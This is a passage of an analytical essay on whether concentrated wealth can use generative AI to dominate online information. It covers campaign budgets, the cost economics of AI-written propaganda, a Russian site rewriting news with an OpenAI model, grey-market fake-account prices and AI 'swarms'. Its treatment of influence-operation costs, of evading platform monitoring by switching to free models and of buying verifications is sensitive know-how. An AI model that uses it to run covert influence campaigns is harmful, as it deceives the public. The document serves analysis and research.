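# Whether concentrated wealth can use generative AI to dominate online information, and what that means for concentration of power

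## The claim and what it depends on

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request; the ones that produce text are called large language models, or LLMs. A number of researchers, campaigners and technologists argue that these systems could let whoever has the most money control public debate. Their argument is roughly that persuasive material used to require paid writers, designers and film crews, but AI can now produce it very cheaply. On this view, anyone with a large budget can make as much of it as they like, pay to put it in front of people, and change what those people believe. If they also own a social network or an AI model, they can slant what people see there too. Since opinion shapes elections and laws, they gain political power, which they can use to protect their fortune.

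The information environment is everything from which a population learns about public affairs, including newspapers, broadcasters, social media feeds, search results and, more recently, the answers of AI systems. Reach is the number of people who see a message. A program can write a million posts overnight, but if nobody sees them, their reach is zero. So the claim that AI will "flood" the internet is about how much it will produce, and doesn't by itself imply that many people will see it.

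Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of making persuasive content.
2. Money turns that content into reach.
3. Reach changes opinions.
4. Owning the platforms and the AI models gives a further advantage.
5. Influence over opinion brings political power, which protects the wealth behind it.

The step about cost is the easiest to believe, but on its own it proves the least. Even if content cost nothing, people might not read it, might not be persuaded by it, or might change their minds without legislators taking any notice. The argument can survive without the step about ownership, because a rich actor who owns no platform can still buy adverts on one. It needs all of the other four steps. The last of those four turns the chain into a loop and leads to power concentration, in which a small group makes the decisions that matter and others cannot check it. The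 careers non-profit 80,000 Hours has given its own account of power concentration.

Money can also buy power more directly. Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 United States election, according to official filings reported in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, 2025). More than $50 million of it paid for cash giveaways meant to encourage voter registration. Musk then had extraordinary access to the new administration. None of this required AI, and the access may owe more to the winning candidate's gratitude than to any change in what voters believed. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), an essay by a security technologist and a data scientist, describes a smaller case. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers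 sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Such cases are good evidence that wealth buys power, but not that it does so by influencing what the public reads and believes, which is the claim at issue here.

### Who has the money, and what it buys

"A few actors" covers four different kinds, and evidence about one kind often has little bearing on another. Rich individuals spend their own money and need nobody's permission. AI and platform companies, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, answer to investors, but they run the systems through which messages pass. Funded political groups pool donations; the largest in the United States are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. States have both money and public authority. *Polarization by Design*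 (2025), Kunievsky's formal model of opinion-shaping, lists school curricula, public broadcasting, subsidised media, patronage and propaganda among the tools that states and parties have used in the past.

One person can fit several of these categories. Musk is the richest individual in the world, owns the social network X, founded the AI company xAI and set up the super PAC America PAC. Actors in the same category also don't necessarily share the same goals. Schneier and Sanders describe a 2026 Democratic congressional primary in New York in which political committees linked to OpenAI and to Anthropic spent millions on opposite sides of the question of AI safety. They regard this as marketing on both sides, since both firms gain from the idea that their products are immensely powerful. They may be right, but money on opposite sides of a race at least partly cancels out, and anyone who argues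 that "the rich" dominate has to explain why they would agree on what to say.

Money can buy three things in the information environment. The first is content, meaning words, pictures and films. The second is distribution, meaning airtime, adverts, people knocking on doors, or accounts that pass a message along. The third is ownership of the channel.

Prices for channels vary widely. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post for $250 million in 2013, according to Observer's *The Tech Titans and Billionaire Heirs Who Own America’s Newsrooms* (2026). Musk paid $44 billion, debt included, for Twitter (now X) in 2022, a price recorded in Forbes' *Ovo je 10 najbogatijih ljudi na svijetu u studenom*. In March 2025 xAI bought the network from him, so one company now held both a large platform and a maker of AI models. The family of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software firm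 Oracle, has gone furthest in buying news outlets. Capdepon Sendra's *Los Ellison, los amigos de Trump detrás de TikTok, Paramount* puts the price of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, at $111 billion, and the price of the deal for TikTok's American arm, in which Oracle is one of several investors, at $14 billion.

Generative AI directly lowers the cost of producing content, but not the cost of distributing it or of owning media outlets. An evening television slot costs as much as it did before, and so does buying a newspaper. Anyone who claims that AI changes the balance of power therefore needs to explain how cheaper content affects distribution and ownership.

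### The older worry about press owners

People feared rich men's ownership of the news long before AI. The best-known statement of this fear is *The Media Monopoly*, by the American journalist Ben Bagdikian, which went through seven editions between 1983 and 2004. Bagdikian counted the firms that controlled the newspapers, broadcasters and publishers most Americans relied on, and in the later editions he counted five. He argued that this small group of owners was changing the country's politics. Scholars have since generalised the worry as media capture, in which governments, companies or powerful individuals gain control of nominally independent outlets and run them for their own ends. Unlike censorship, capture works indirectly. An owner appoints the editor, a ministry places or withholds its advertising, or a regulator grants or delays a licence. Hungary, Turkey, Russia and Mexico are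 the usual examples.

*Media Capture* (2026), an openly partisan tool for organisers by the campaign group MediaJustice, applies the idea to technology fortunes. It names three routes to capture: owning outlets, funding newsrooms until they depend on the money, and controlling the platforms where people find news. Its leading case is the Ellisons, whose company Paramount later completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, according to *Trump-Allied Oligarchs Cleared to Take Over Entertainment and TV News Behemoth*, from the critical radio programme Between The Lines. The purchase put CBS News and CNN under the same owner. A settlement with state attorneys general requires the company to create a board for editorial independence, but the company's own directors will appoint all five members.

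But owners do not always get what they paid for. The telecoms company AT&T announced an $80 billion merger with Time Warner, CNN's parent at the time, in 2016, and later sold its media holdings. The Washington Post lost at least 250,000 subscribers in 2024 after it declined to endorse Kamala Harris for president, and it lost $100 million in 2025. Control over what a newspaper prints is one thing and control over who goes on reading it is another, and the second is what the five-step argument needs. (Economists measure the concentration of ownership with indices built from market shares, which have to reckon with the same distinction.)

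### Private fortunes beside the cost of a campaign

Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 Forbes estimated Musk's fortune at $890 billion and the combined wealth of the ten richest people, all American men, at $2.8 trillion. Bezos came next with $377 billion. iG's *Musk atinge US$ 890 bi; chefe da Nvidia perde US$ 44 bi* (2026), using the same ranking, listed Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, at $244 billion and $225 billion, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at $218 billion. Almost all of these last three men's wealth is in shares of companies that run the search engine, the video site and the social networks where a large part of the public gets its news.

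These figures are estimates, and they fluctuate. TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) cites a rival index from Bloomberg, which put Musk's wealth at $902 billion on 3 December, nearly twice the figure of a year before, and above $1 trillion for almost a fortnight in June. IBTimes' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) cautions that most such wealth is in shares, which owners cannot easily turn into cash. Owners can borrow against their shares, as Musk has done, but the full $890 billion is not available to spend on a campaign.

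Even after a heavy discount, Musk's fortune is far larger than total spending on the 2026 US midterm elections. The research group OpenSecrets projected that spending at $11.9 billion, a record for a midterm and about 30 per cent above 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million* (2026). Musk's fortune grew by $22 billion in November. He was also the largest individual donor, though sources differ on the amount, and Outlook India's *US Midterms* (2026) gives both $445 million and nearly $500 million. The table compares these sums with a fortune of $890 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

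| Item | Price | Share of $890 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2013 | $250 million | 0.03% |
| Musk's giving, 2026 midterms | $445–500 million | 0.05–0.06% |
| All spending on the 2026 midterms | $11.9 billion | 1.3% |
| TikTok's American arm | $14 billion | 1.6% |
| Twitter, 2022 | $44 billion | 4.9% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery, 2026 | $111 billion | 12.5% |

The table is consistent with the very richest already being able to afford all the persuasive content anyone could make, even at the old prices for human writers. Musk gave about 0.05% of his fortune, so the cost of content was hardly what held him back. This reading is less convenient for the argument than taking the table as proof that the richest can buy whatever election they like, but it fits the table at least as well.

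Campaign spending supports the same conclusion. *Political Projection Report* (2026), from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, projected $11.6 billion of political adverts for the 2025–26 cycle, including races for governor and local office. Broadcast television accounts for $5.6 billion of this and digital advertising for $1.6 billion. Most of the money pays for airtime, which AI does not make cheaper. Cheaper content alone would therefore not be enough to make the richest dominant. AI would have to give them something that money could not buy before, such as a skilled advocate to persuade each voter, or influence over the system that answers voters' questions.

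### Two rival predictions

Writers who worry about concentration of power predict that cheap persuasion will strengthen the already rich. Schneier and Sanders, who are among them, call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society, but they mostly mean political donations and the capture of whole industries, and only in small part the information environment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI concentrates power among those who deploy it, but conceded that this power is "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both American parties have voiced a similar fear about a handful of companies.

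Research on persuasion comes closer to the five steps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that training a model further after its initial build could make it considerably more persuasive. The paper warns that powerful actors with privileged access to such methods could gain a substantial advantage and concentrate their power further. In Kunievsky's model, elites have a motive to use persuasion this way, because as it gets cheaper, public preferences become "closer to a choice variable for elites", meaning that elites can pay to shape preferences they once had to work around. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how people use these tools in Taiwan and India, identified the most serious danger as narrative dominance, which means planting and amplifying a storyline or distracting from a rival one. A campaign can do this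 without lying, and cheap content helps by increasing the volume it can publish.

The opposite prediction is that cheap tools let poorer actors catch up. A small charity that could never afford a good speechwriter can now get something like one for the price of a subscription. This view has fewer committed defenders. In a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities, that persuasive AI could consolidate power or do the opposite. Some of the best support for the second comes, surprisingly, from Schneier and Sanders, who point out that Chinese laboratories are making frontier-class models smaller and cheaper to run, that anyone can download open-weight models for free, and that skilled users already run them on their own computers. If that continues, the richest actors may not be the only ones with the most persuasive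 AI for long.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one campaign has $100 million, its rival has $1 million, and a decent set of adverts costs either of them $900,000 to make. The rich campaign has $99.1 million left for airtime and the poor one has $100,000, a ratio of 991 to 1. If AI makes the adverts for free, the ratio falls to 100 to 1. The poor campaign can then buy ten times as much airtime as before, but it is still far behind because cheap content can narrow the gap in reach only as far as the gap in budgets.

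In one-to-one conversation, by contrast, lower costs can help the poorer campaign. If a persuasive exchange with one voter costs $10 of a canvasser's time, the rich campaign can afford ten million exchanges and the poor one 100,000. If AI cuts that to ten cents, the rich campaign can afford a billion, several times the number of voters in the United States, and the poor one can afford ten million. The poor campaign gains ground because the rich one runs out of voters before it runs out of money. This assumes that voters are willing to talk to either campaign's AI, that getting their attention costs nothing extra, and that both campaigns have equally good AI. These assumptions need to be tested, and if any of them fails in the rich campaign's favour, the advantage shifts back to it.

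Both predictions could also come true together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that where both sides of a contest can get the most capable systems, power could flow to the companies that build and control those systems, even if all users had equal access. A poor campaign might then catch up with a rich one while both grew dependent on the same supplier. Whether AI companies are gaining leverage is therefore a separate question from whether rich donors are gaining it over small campaigns, and evidence on one would not settle the other.

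## Whether cheap content favours large budgets

A campaign's costs come in three parts. Some are fixed, in that the campaign pays them before it publishes anything. These include staff, strategy, research on voters and, for an influence operation (a coordinated campaign to shift opinion that hides who is behind it), a stock of fake accounts. After that the campaign pays to make each item, whether a post or a film, and pays again to get it seen. A campaign that makes *n* items at *m* dollars each, and buys *v* viewings at *d* dollars each, spends

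F + *nm* + *vd*

where F is the fixed cost. Generative AI mostly cuts *m*. It may trim F a little, since a campaign that writes with AI needs fewer staff, but it leaves *d* as it was, except in conversation, where a canvasser's wage pays for the words and their delivery alike.

### What film costs with and without AI

The largest reported saving is on film. Fred Davis, who makes campaign adverts, told The New York Times that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The AI researcher Etzioni (2026) repeated the figure in *Etzioni on AI*, and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) took it from that column. It is one practitioner's estimate for one scene, and few campaign adverts have ever included a scene that expensive. The saving arises because a campaign using AI needs no camera crew, actors or special-effects editors, as a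 policy analyst explained in The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*.

Other accounts also describe falling production costs, though many come from people selling the service. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies made a 30-second spoof game show for a super PAC in a day, at a small fraction of the cost of filming one, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Parody Tool*. An earlier Democratic launch video, which combined real footage with AI imagery, took three days and cost about $60,000, its maker said in Campaigns & Elections' *An AI-Driven Launch Ad*. Lower production costs don't always mean lower prices. The Dor Brothers, a German AI studio, charges about $235,000 for its larger adverts, Semafor reported. If generating the pictures costs much less than that, the studio is keeping the difference rather than passing it on to the client.

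Candidates without much money have noticed that AI makes adverts cheaper. In Spectrum News' *Campaign ad utilizes artificial intelligence, raise questions about 2026 impact* (2025), Esther Kim Varet, an art dealer running for Congress in California, says her husband took 30 minutes to make an advert that would otherwise have cost half a million dollars. That estimate looks high for three invented people talking to a camera, given that the $60,000 video included a day of real shooting. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) quotes an enthusiast who says a candidate who learns AI well can make a commercial "just as good as the candidate that has $50 million in the bank". The commercial might well be as good, but the richer candidate can still spend the $50 million on airtime.

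Cheaper film reduces an advantage large campaigns have, that of spreading production costs over a bigger audience. Suppose a rich campaign and a poor one each make a $2 million scene, and the rich one pays for 20 million viewings and the poor one for one million (the audience figures are invented). Production costs the rich campaign ten cents a viewing and the poor one $2. If the scene costs $200,000 instead, the rich campaign's cost falls by nine cents, to one cent, and the poor campaign's falls by $1.80, to 20 cents. But the poor campaign must still be able to afford the scene. A spokeswoman for the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS that AI appeals to small campaigns without a $200,000 production budget, and Davis's scene costs $200,000 even after the saving. Such campaigns gain more from what they can make with a phone in half an hour.

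### The price of a written post

Text was cheap well before AI. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses reported wages and quotas from Russian operations to estimate what a propagandist pays for short social media posts. Workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

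Musser then compared this with a team in which an AI drafts posts and a person approves or rejects them. The team is cheaper when

(*w*/(α*L*) + IC) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster a person can review posts than write them, IC is the cost of generating one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use. Because generation costs so little, the condition is roughly α > 1/*p*. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, one usable draft in four is enough to break even. Musser tried values of α between 2 and 10 and found an average break-even point of 25 per cent usable drafts. If 75 per cent of drafts were usable, an operator would save more than $3 million over ten million posts, about two thirds of the cost of having people write them.

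The prices in that paper are out of date. Musser used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at $0.00006 a token (a word or part of one), or about a quarter of a cent a post. An older OpenAI model was already 30 times cheaper. Later price cuts make little difference to the total cost of a post. On Musser's averages, a post would still cost about ten cents even if every draft were usable, and about nine cents of that would pay the human reviewer, so free text generation would save only about one cent.

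Removing the reviewer saves more. By the same figures, an unreviewed post costs about a cent, so ten million posts cost about $100,000 instead of $4.4 million. Musser expected few operators to do this with the models of 2023, except where the aim was distraction and quality didn't matter. Some legitimate campaigns may already be close to working without review. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), the makers of one texting service claim that their bots answer voters within 30 seconds in any language, which leaves little time for anyone to check the reply.

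The very rich could already afford $4.4 million, so the organisations that gain are those that have $100,000 but could never have raised $4.4 million. There is some sign of such organisations in the market for covert influence. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the disinformation-tracking firm Alethea said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell these services, though their clients may include rich states.

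Two of Musser's other results also favour smaller actors. States were unlikely to save money by training their own propaganda models, even if they ran many large operations a year, so being able to afford one gave them little advantage on cost. And an AI company that detects and blocks propagandists can do little to price them out if they can switch to a free model. Ideal monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign if propagandists had no alternative model. If a free model performed 90 per cent as well, and both models produced usable output more than half the time, the added cost fell below $250,000.

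All of this concerns writing, which may be the smaller part of the cost. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing content. Staffing at Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran influence operations around the 2016 United States election, is consistent with this. The study *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports, in its review of earlier work, that 400 people there produced almost 1,000 items a week at the peak, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. At the slowest writing speed in Musser's data, five full-time workers could write 1,000 short posts a week. Some items were blogs and memes, which take longer, and the count may leave out much of what the staff did. Still, the gap between five people and 400 is hard to explain if most of the labour went into writing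 posts.

### How a lead in budgets becomes a lead in influence

Economists often describe rivals who spend against each other with a simple formula. If one side spends A and the other spends B, the first side's share of influence is

A^r / (A^r + B^r)

The exponent *r* sets how strongly a lead in spending carries over into influence. At *r* = 0, money makes no difference and each side gets half. At *r* = 1, a side's share of influence equals its share of spending. Above 1, the bigger spender's share of influence is larger than its share of spending. For example, a side with ten times the other's budget gets 76 per cent of the influence at *r* = 0.5, 91 per cent at *r* = 1 and 97 per cent at *r* = 1.5.

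Now suppose AI lets both sides buy five times as much material per dollar. A becomes 5A and B becomes 5B, so 5^r appears in every term and cancels out. The public sees five times as much material, but each side's share stays the same. An equal price cut, however large, is therefore no reason to expect the rich to gain a larger share.

The result changes if AI removes a fixed cost, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small budget. Suppose the two campaigns in the earlier example, with budgets of $100 million and $1 million, each had to pay $900,000 for a set of adverts before buying airtime. If the formula counts only airtime as spending, the poorer campaign's share of influence is as follows.

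| *r* | Adverts cost $900,000 | Adverts cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The poorer side gains in every row but still ends up with very little. AI can favour large budgets only by raising *r*, which means making each extra dollar more useful to the side that already has the most.

Cheap content could favour large budgets by making it possible to test many more adverts. When adverts were expensive to film, even a rich campaign made only a few. If they are nearly free, it can make a thousand, show each to a sample of voters and keep the best. But the gain from adding versions shrinks. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of ten versions beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, the best of 100 by about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2, so a hundred times as many versions roughly doubles the gain. These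 figures also assume that the tests identify the best version. Testing favours large budgets only because it takes many viewers to tell a slightly better advert from a slightly worse one, and the campaign pays the full price to reach them.

Private data could have a similar effect. Vector Political, a consultancy that sells AI texting, told OPB that it had sent 2.5 million messages in a year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, and that campaigns had never listened on such a scale. The company has an interest in saying so, and its figures amount to about one conversation per hundred messages. But a campaign that holds thousands of conversations learns what worries voters, and its rivals can't see the transcripts. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) raises the possibility that data AI companies gathered during the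 midterms will help aim later adverts at very narrow audiences. If so, spending in one election would make spending in the next more effective, and a lead could grow over time.

The third way is better models. Musser found that states gain little from training their own, but the finding is about the cost of posts. A specially trained model might still persuade more people, as Hackenburg and colleagues' work on training models to persuade suggests. Campaigns may also differ in the tools they can buy. In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Schneier describes an apparent investment gap between the technology firms aligned with the two American parties, and notes that one progressive fund has put $50 million into such ventures since 2017.

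Other forces push *r* down. A voter who has seen an advert nine times probably learns little from the tenth, and the richest campaign spends its last million on people it has already reached. Free models narrow the gap in quality. Novelty can also give a poor candidate reach that money didn't buy. Kim Varet's advert drew national attention because everyone in it was fake, though that will hardly work once every campaign does it. The formula can't show which forces are stronger, so that has to be measured. Testing and private data look like the more durable advantages of a large budget, since both depend on reaching many people, which AI has not made much cheaper except in conversation.

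### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Direct evidence on what cheap content does for a well-resourced actor is rare, because propagandists don't publish their financial accounts. The best case, which involves a state, is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative Propaganda* (not the study of Taiwan and India with the same main title). They copied nearly every post on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles it ran between April and November that year.

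Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. From that date, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant. The date is known because the operators carelessly published some articles with the model's notes still attached, including one that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. The operators also had the model score incoming stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to run.

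Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that, which makes the figure more conservative. They couldn't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff, and they had no information about costs. The AI replaced copying and pasting, which is about as cheap as publishing gets, so the increase is weak evidence of how AI compares with paid writers.

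AI did give the operators a wider choice of material. Copying had limited them to outlets that already had the right slant, but with a model they could turn a neutral story, or one in Russian, into a slanted one in English. Individual articles covered more topics, and the site carried more about guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Original wording also helps a propagandist avoid detection, as Musser had pointed out, because identical text is one of the main signs investigators use to spot a coordinated campaign.

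To test whether the new articles were less convincing, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. One group read articles from before the switch and another read articles from after it, then readers rated how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Both sets raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups found the site equally credible. With 880 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference in persuasiveness, but its results make a large loss of quality unlikely.

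Survey participants were paid to read the articles, so the survey did not measure how many people would have come across them otherwise. DC Weekly's most successful story was a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The operators had carefully crafted that story and about a dozen others, and a wider network of accounts and foreign outlets spread them. The thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. Such articles still have some value to a propagandist, especially one who needs to start again, and after the exposure the same operation quickly put up several near-identical sites. But it isn't obvious that more rewritten articles would have brought the yacht story more readers.

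### The objection that supply was never the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) turn this doubt into a general argument. They argue that more misinformation leads to more consumption only if it was scarce before or people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, most of it free, yet the average user sees very little of it. Most of the consumption is by a small group of very active users, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which again suggests that the difference is in demand.

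They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would not see better-made falsehoods elsewhere. AI can also help honest journalists. Because people read far more reliable news than misinformation, the authors calculate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

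Some of this has held up. Simon and Altay's later piece, *Generative AI and elections*, still called the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". After the 2026 midterms, in which sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-made adverts, strategists told NHPR that the adverts had made no memorable difference. The demand argument would predict this, though the evidence is expert opinion rather than measurement.

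One reply is that quantity can persuade by repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that campaigns have long exploited this by posting one text from many accounts, and raises the concern that AI could make the tactic more effective. An AI can word the same claim differently each time, which makes the repetition harder to notice. The reply has some force, but repetition only works on people who see the message more than once, so campaigns are still limited by their reach.

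Conversation is a harder problem for the objection. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that form relationships with voters and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Political bots that talk to voters at length are now a commercial product, and the consultancy quoted by OPB says some people talk to its agent for hours. These bots are milder than the ones dismissed in 2023, since nothing suggests that they lie. But a person who chats with a bot for hours gives it a great deal of the attention that the objection treats as scarce.

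The objection is also narrower than the claim it is often used against, because it concerns falsehoods that people seek out or stumble upon. A rich actor can pay to show a true message to people who never asked for it, and a television advert doesn't depend on demand in the way a conspiracy website does. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, not the cost of creating content. If they are right, AI-made content adds little to the power of money, but money keeps whatever power it already had because it can still buy reach.

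## Buying reach through adverts, fake accounts and AI answers

Reach stays expensive when content gets cheap because it depends on people's time and attention, which AI cannot increase. A campaign competes for a voter's attention with rival campaigns, commercial advertisers and the voter's friends. Even when messages cost almost nothing to send, few people respond. Vector Political's newer figures, reported in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, still show little more than one conversation per hundred texts.

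A campaign can buy adverts, create many fake accounts to spread its message, or publish material hoping chatbots will use it in their answers. A large budget helps much more with some of these methods than with others.

### Adverts and the rising price of attention

When someone opens a social network or a search page, the platform usually sells the advertising space in an automated auction that lasts a fraction of a second. Advertisers set in advance whom they want to reach and how much they will pay. The platform compares the bids, generally favours adverts it expects people to respond to, and charges the winner either its own bid or just enough to beat the runner-up.

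A campaign that wants more viewings has to start winning auctions in which other advertisers bid more. Suppose 100 million viewings are for sale and the best rival bids run evenly from nothing up to 10 cents (the numbers are invented). A campaign that bids 2 cents wins a fifth of the auctions. If it pays the runner-up's price, it pays 1 cent on average, so 20 million viewings cost $200,000. To win 40 million it has to bid 4 cents, the average price rises to 2 cents, and the bill comes to $800,000. Twice the reach costs four times as much. With N viewings on sale and a top rival bid of B, a campaign that spends S gets

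v = √(2NS/B)

viewings, until it has bought them all. Reach grows with the square root of spending, which is the case *r* = 0.5 in the earlier formula for shares of influence, so rising prices shrink a rich campaign's lead without removing it.

The example leaves out competition between the campaigns. If both want to reach the same 50,000 undecided voters in the last week, the richer one can outbid the poorer one for nearly all of them, so its advantage in reach can be larger than its advantage in money. But a national campaign that buys a small share of a vast advertising market hardly affects the price, so its reach grows roughly in line with its spending.

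Cheap content can slightly lower the price of reaching people. Platforms' ad auctions favour adverts that people respond to, so a campaign that has tested hundreds of versions may win with a lower bid than a rival with a dull advert. This makes testing somewhat more valuable, which helps campaigns with large budgets because they can already afford to test more.

Television stations have a limited number of advertising slots and can raise their prices when an election fills them. In the weeks before a vote, American law requires stations to charge candidates their lowest rate, but super PACs pay the market price. A rich donor's dollar can therefore buy less airtime through a super PAC than a candidate's own dollar does, and a donor can get the lower rate by running for office. NOTUS reported that the billionaire Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money running in California's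 2026 primary for governor and came third.

### Fake accounts and the people who see them

To open an account on most platforms, a user must enter a code sent by text message. A grey market sells these verifications to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the market's prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table shows average prices for one verification in the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

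| Country | Price | Platform (worldwide) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

At the British price, 10,000 verifications cost $1,000. A billionaire can get little from this market that a determined student could not.

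A working account costs somewhat more than the list price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one big provider and over 90 per cent with another, largely because platforms have learned to recognise the virtual phone numbers some vendors use. The index draws on a handful of vendors whose prices and stock are openly available, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. Anton Dek, one of its creators, says states often rely on their own closed infrastructure, which would not show up in public prices.

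Fake account prices seem to respond to politics. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. On both apps, an account's phone number shows other users which country it comes from, so a foreign operation needs local numbers. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an operation can use accounts from any country. The pattern fits a surge in demand from influence operations, although the prices alone cannot show who was buying.

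COTSI's researchers cite an estimate that ten euros buys about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. A fake view doesn't itself show the post to a real person. The buyer hopes that the platform's ranking system will count the fake engagement as popularity and show the post to real people, or that readers will mistake the comments for public opinion.

Buying reach through fake accounts can fail badly. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) cites this result but adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. The paper attributes the weak result partly to the limits of human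 labour and argues that AI could remove them.

They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they come in, operate on several platforms and need little human oversight. Researchers have measured some of the abilities a swarm would use. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and DC Weekly published more after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. The Cambridge researchers also point to the earlier discovery of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

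Schroeder and colleagues also predict that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small changes in wording, and make a view look popular in communities that normally disagree with each other. They say the resulting harms would depend largely on how platforms rank posts and what platforms reward. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about Africa, a partly overlapping group (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The group expects teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume and translation.

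A swarm could in principle gain reach without paying for it by winning followers over months of ordinary conversation, which would be a real change from copying one slogan across many accounts. But followers have limited time, so if several actors run swarms on the same network, they compete for the same readers.

One forecast is that if feeds fill with AI-written posts, users and ranking systems may rely more on signs of trust such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities, politicians and big brands, including many who had no part in producing those posts. Schroeder and colleagues note that attention could also shift towards professional journalism, so the outcome might not be all bad.

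A small online audience can still matter if it includes influential people. The paper on Africa cites an estimate that 36 per cent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries covered by a recent survey. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those who are online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may repeat online claims to people who have never used the internet. Members of Congress helped the yacht story spread in a similar way.

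### Getting into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's model learns from a huge body of text during training. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, give the model the text of some of the pages, and have it write a summary with links. Publishers can influence answers faster through search than through training, because a new page can affect an answer as soon as the search finds it. That page is one of hundreds on a well-covered subject, but it may be almost all the model has to work with on an obscure one. Researchers call such a gap in coverage a data void.

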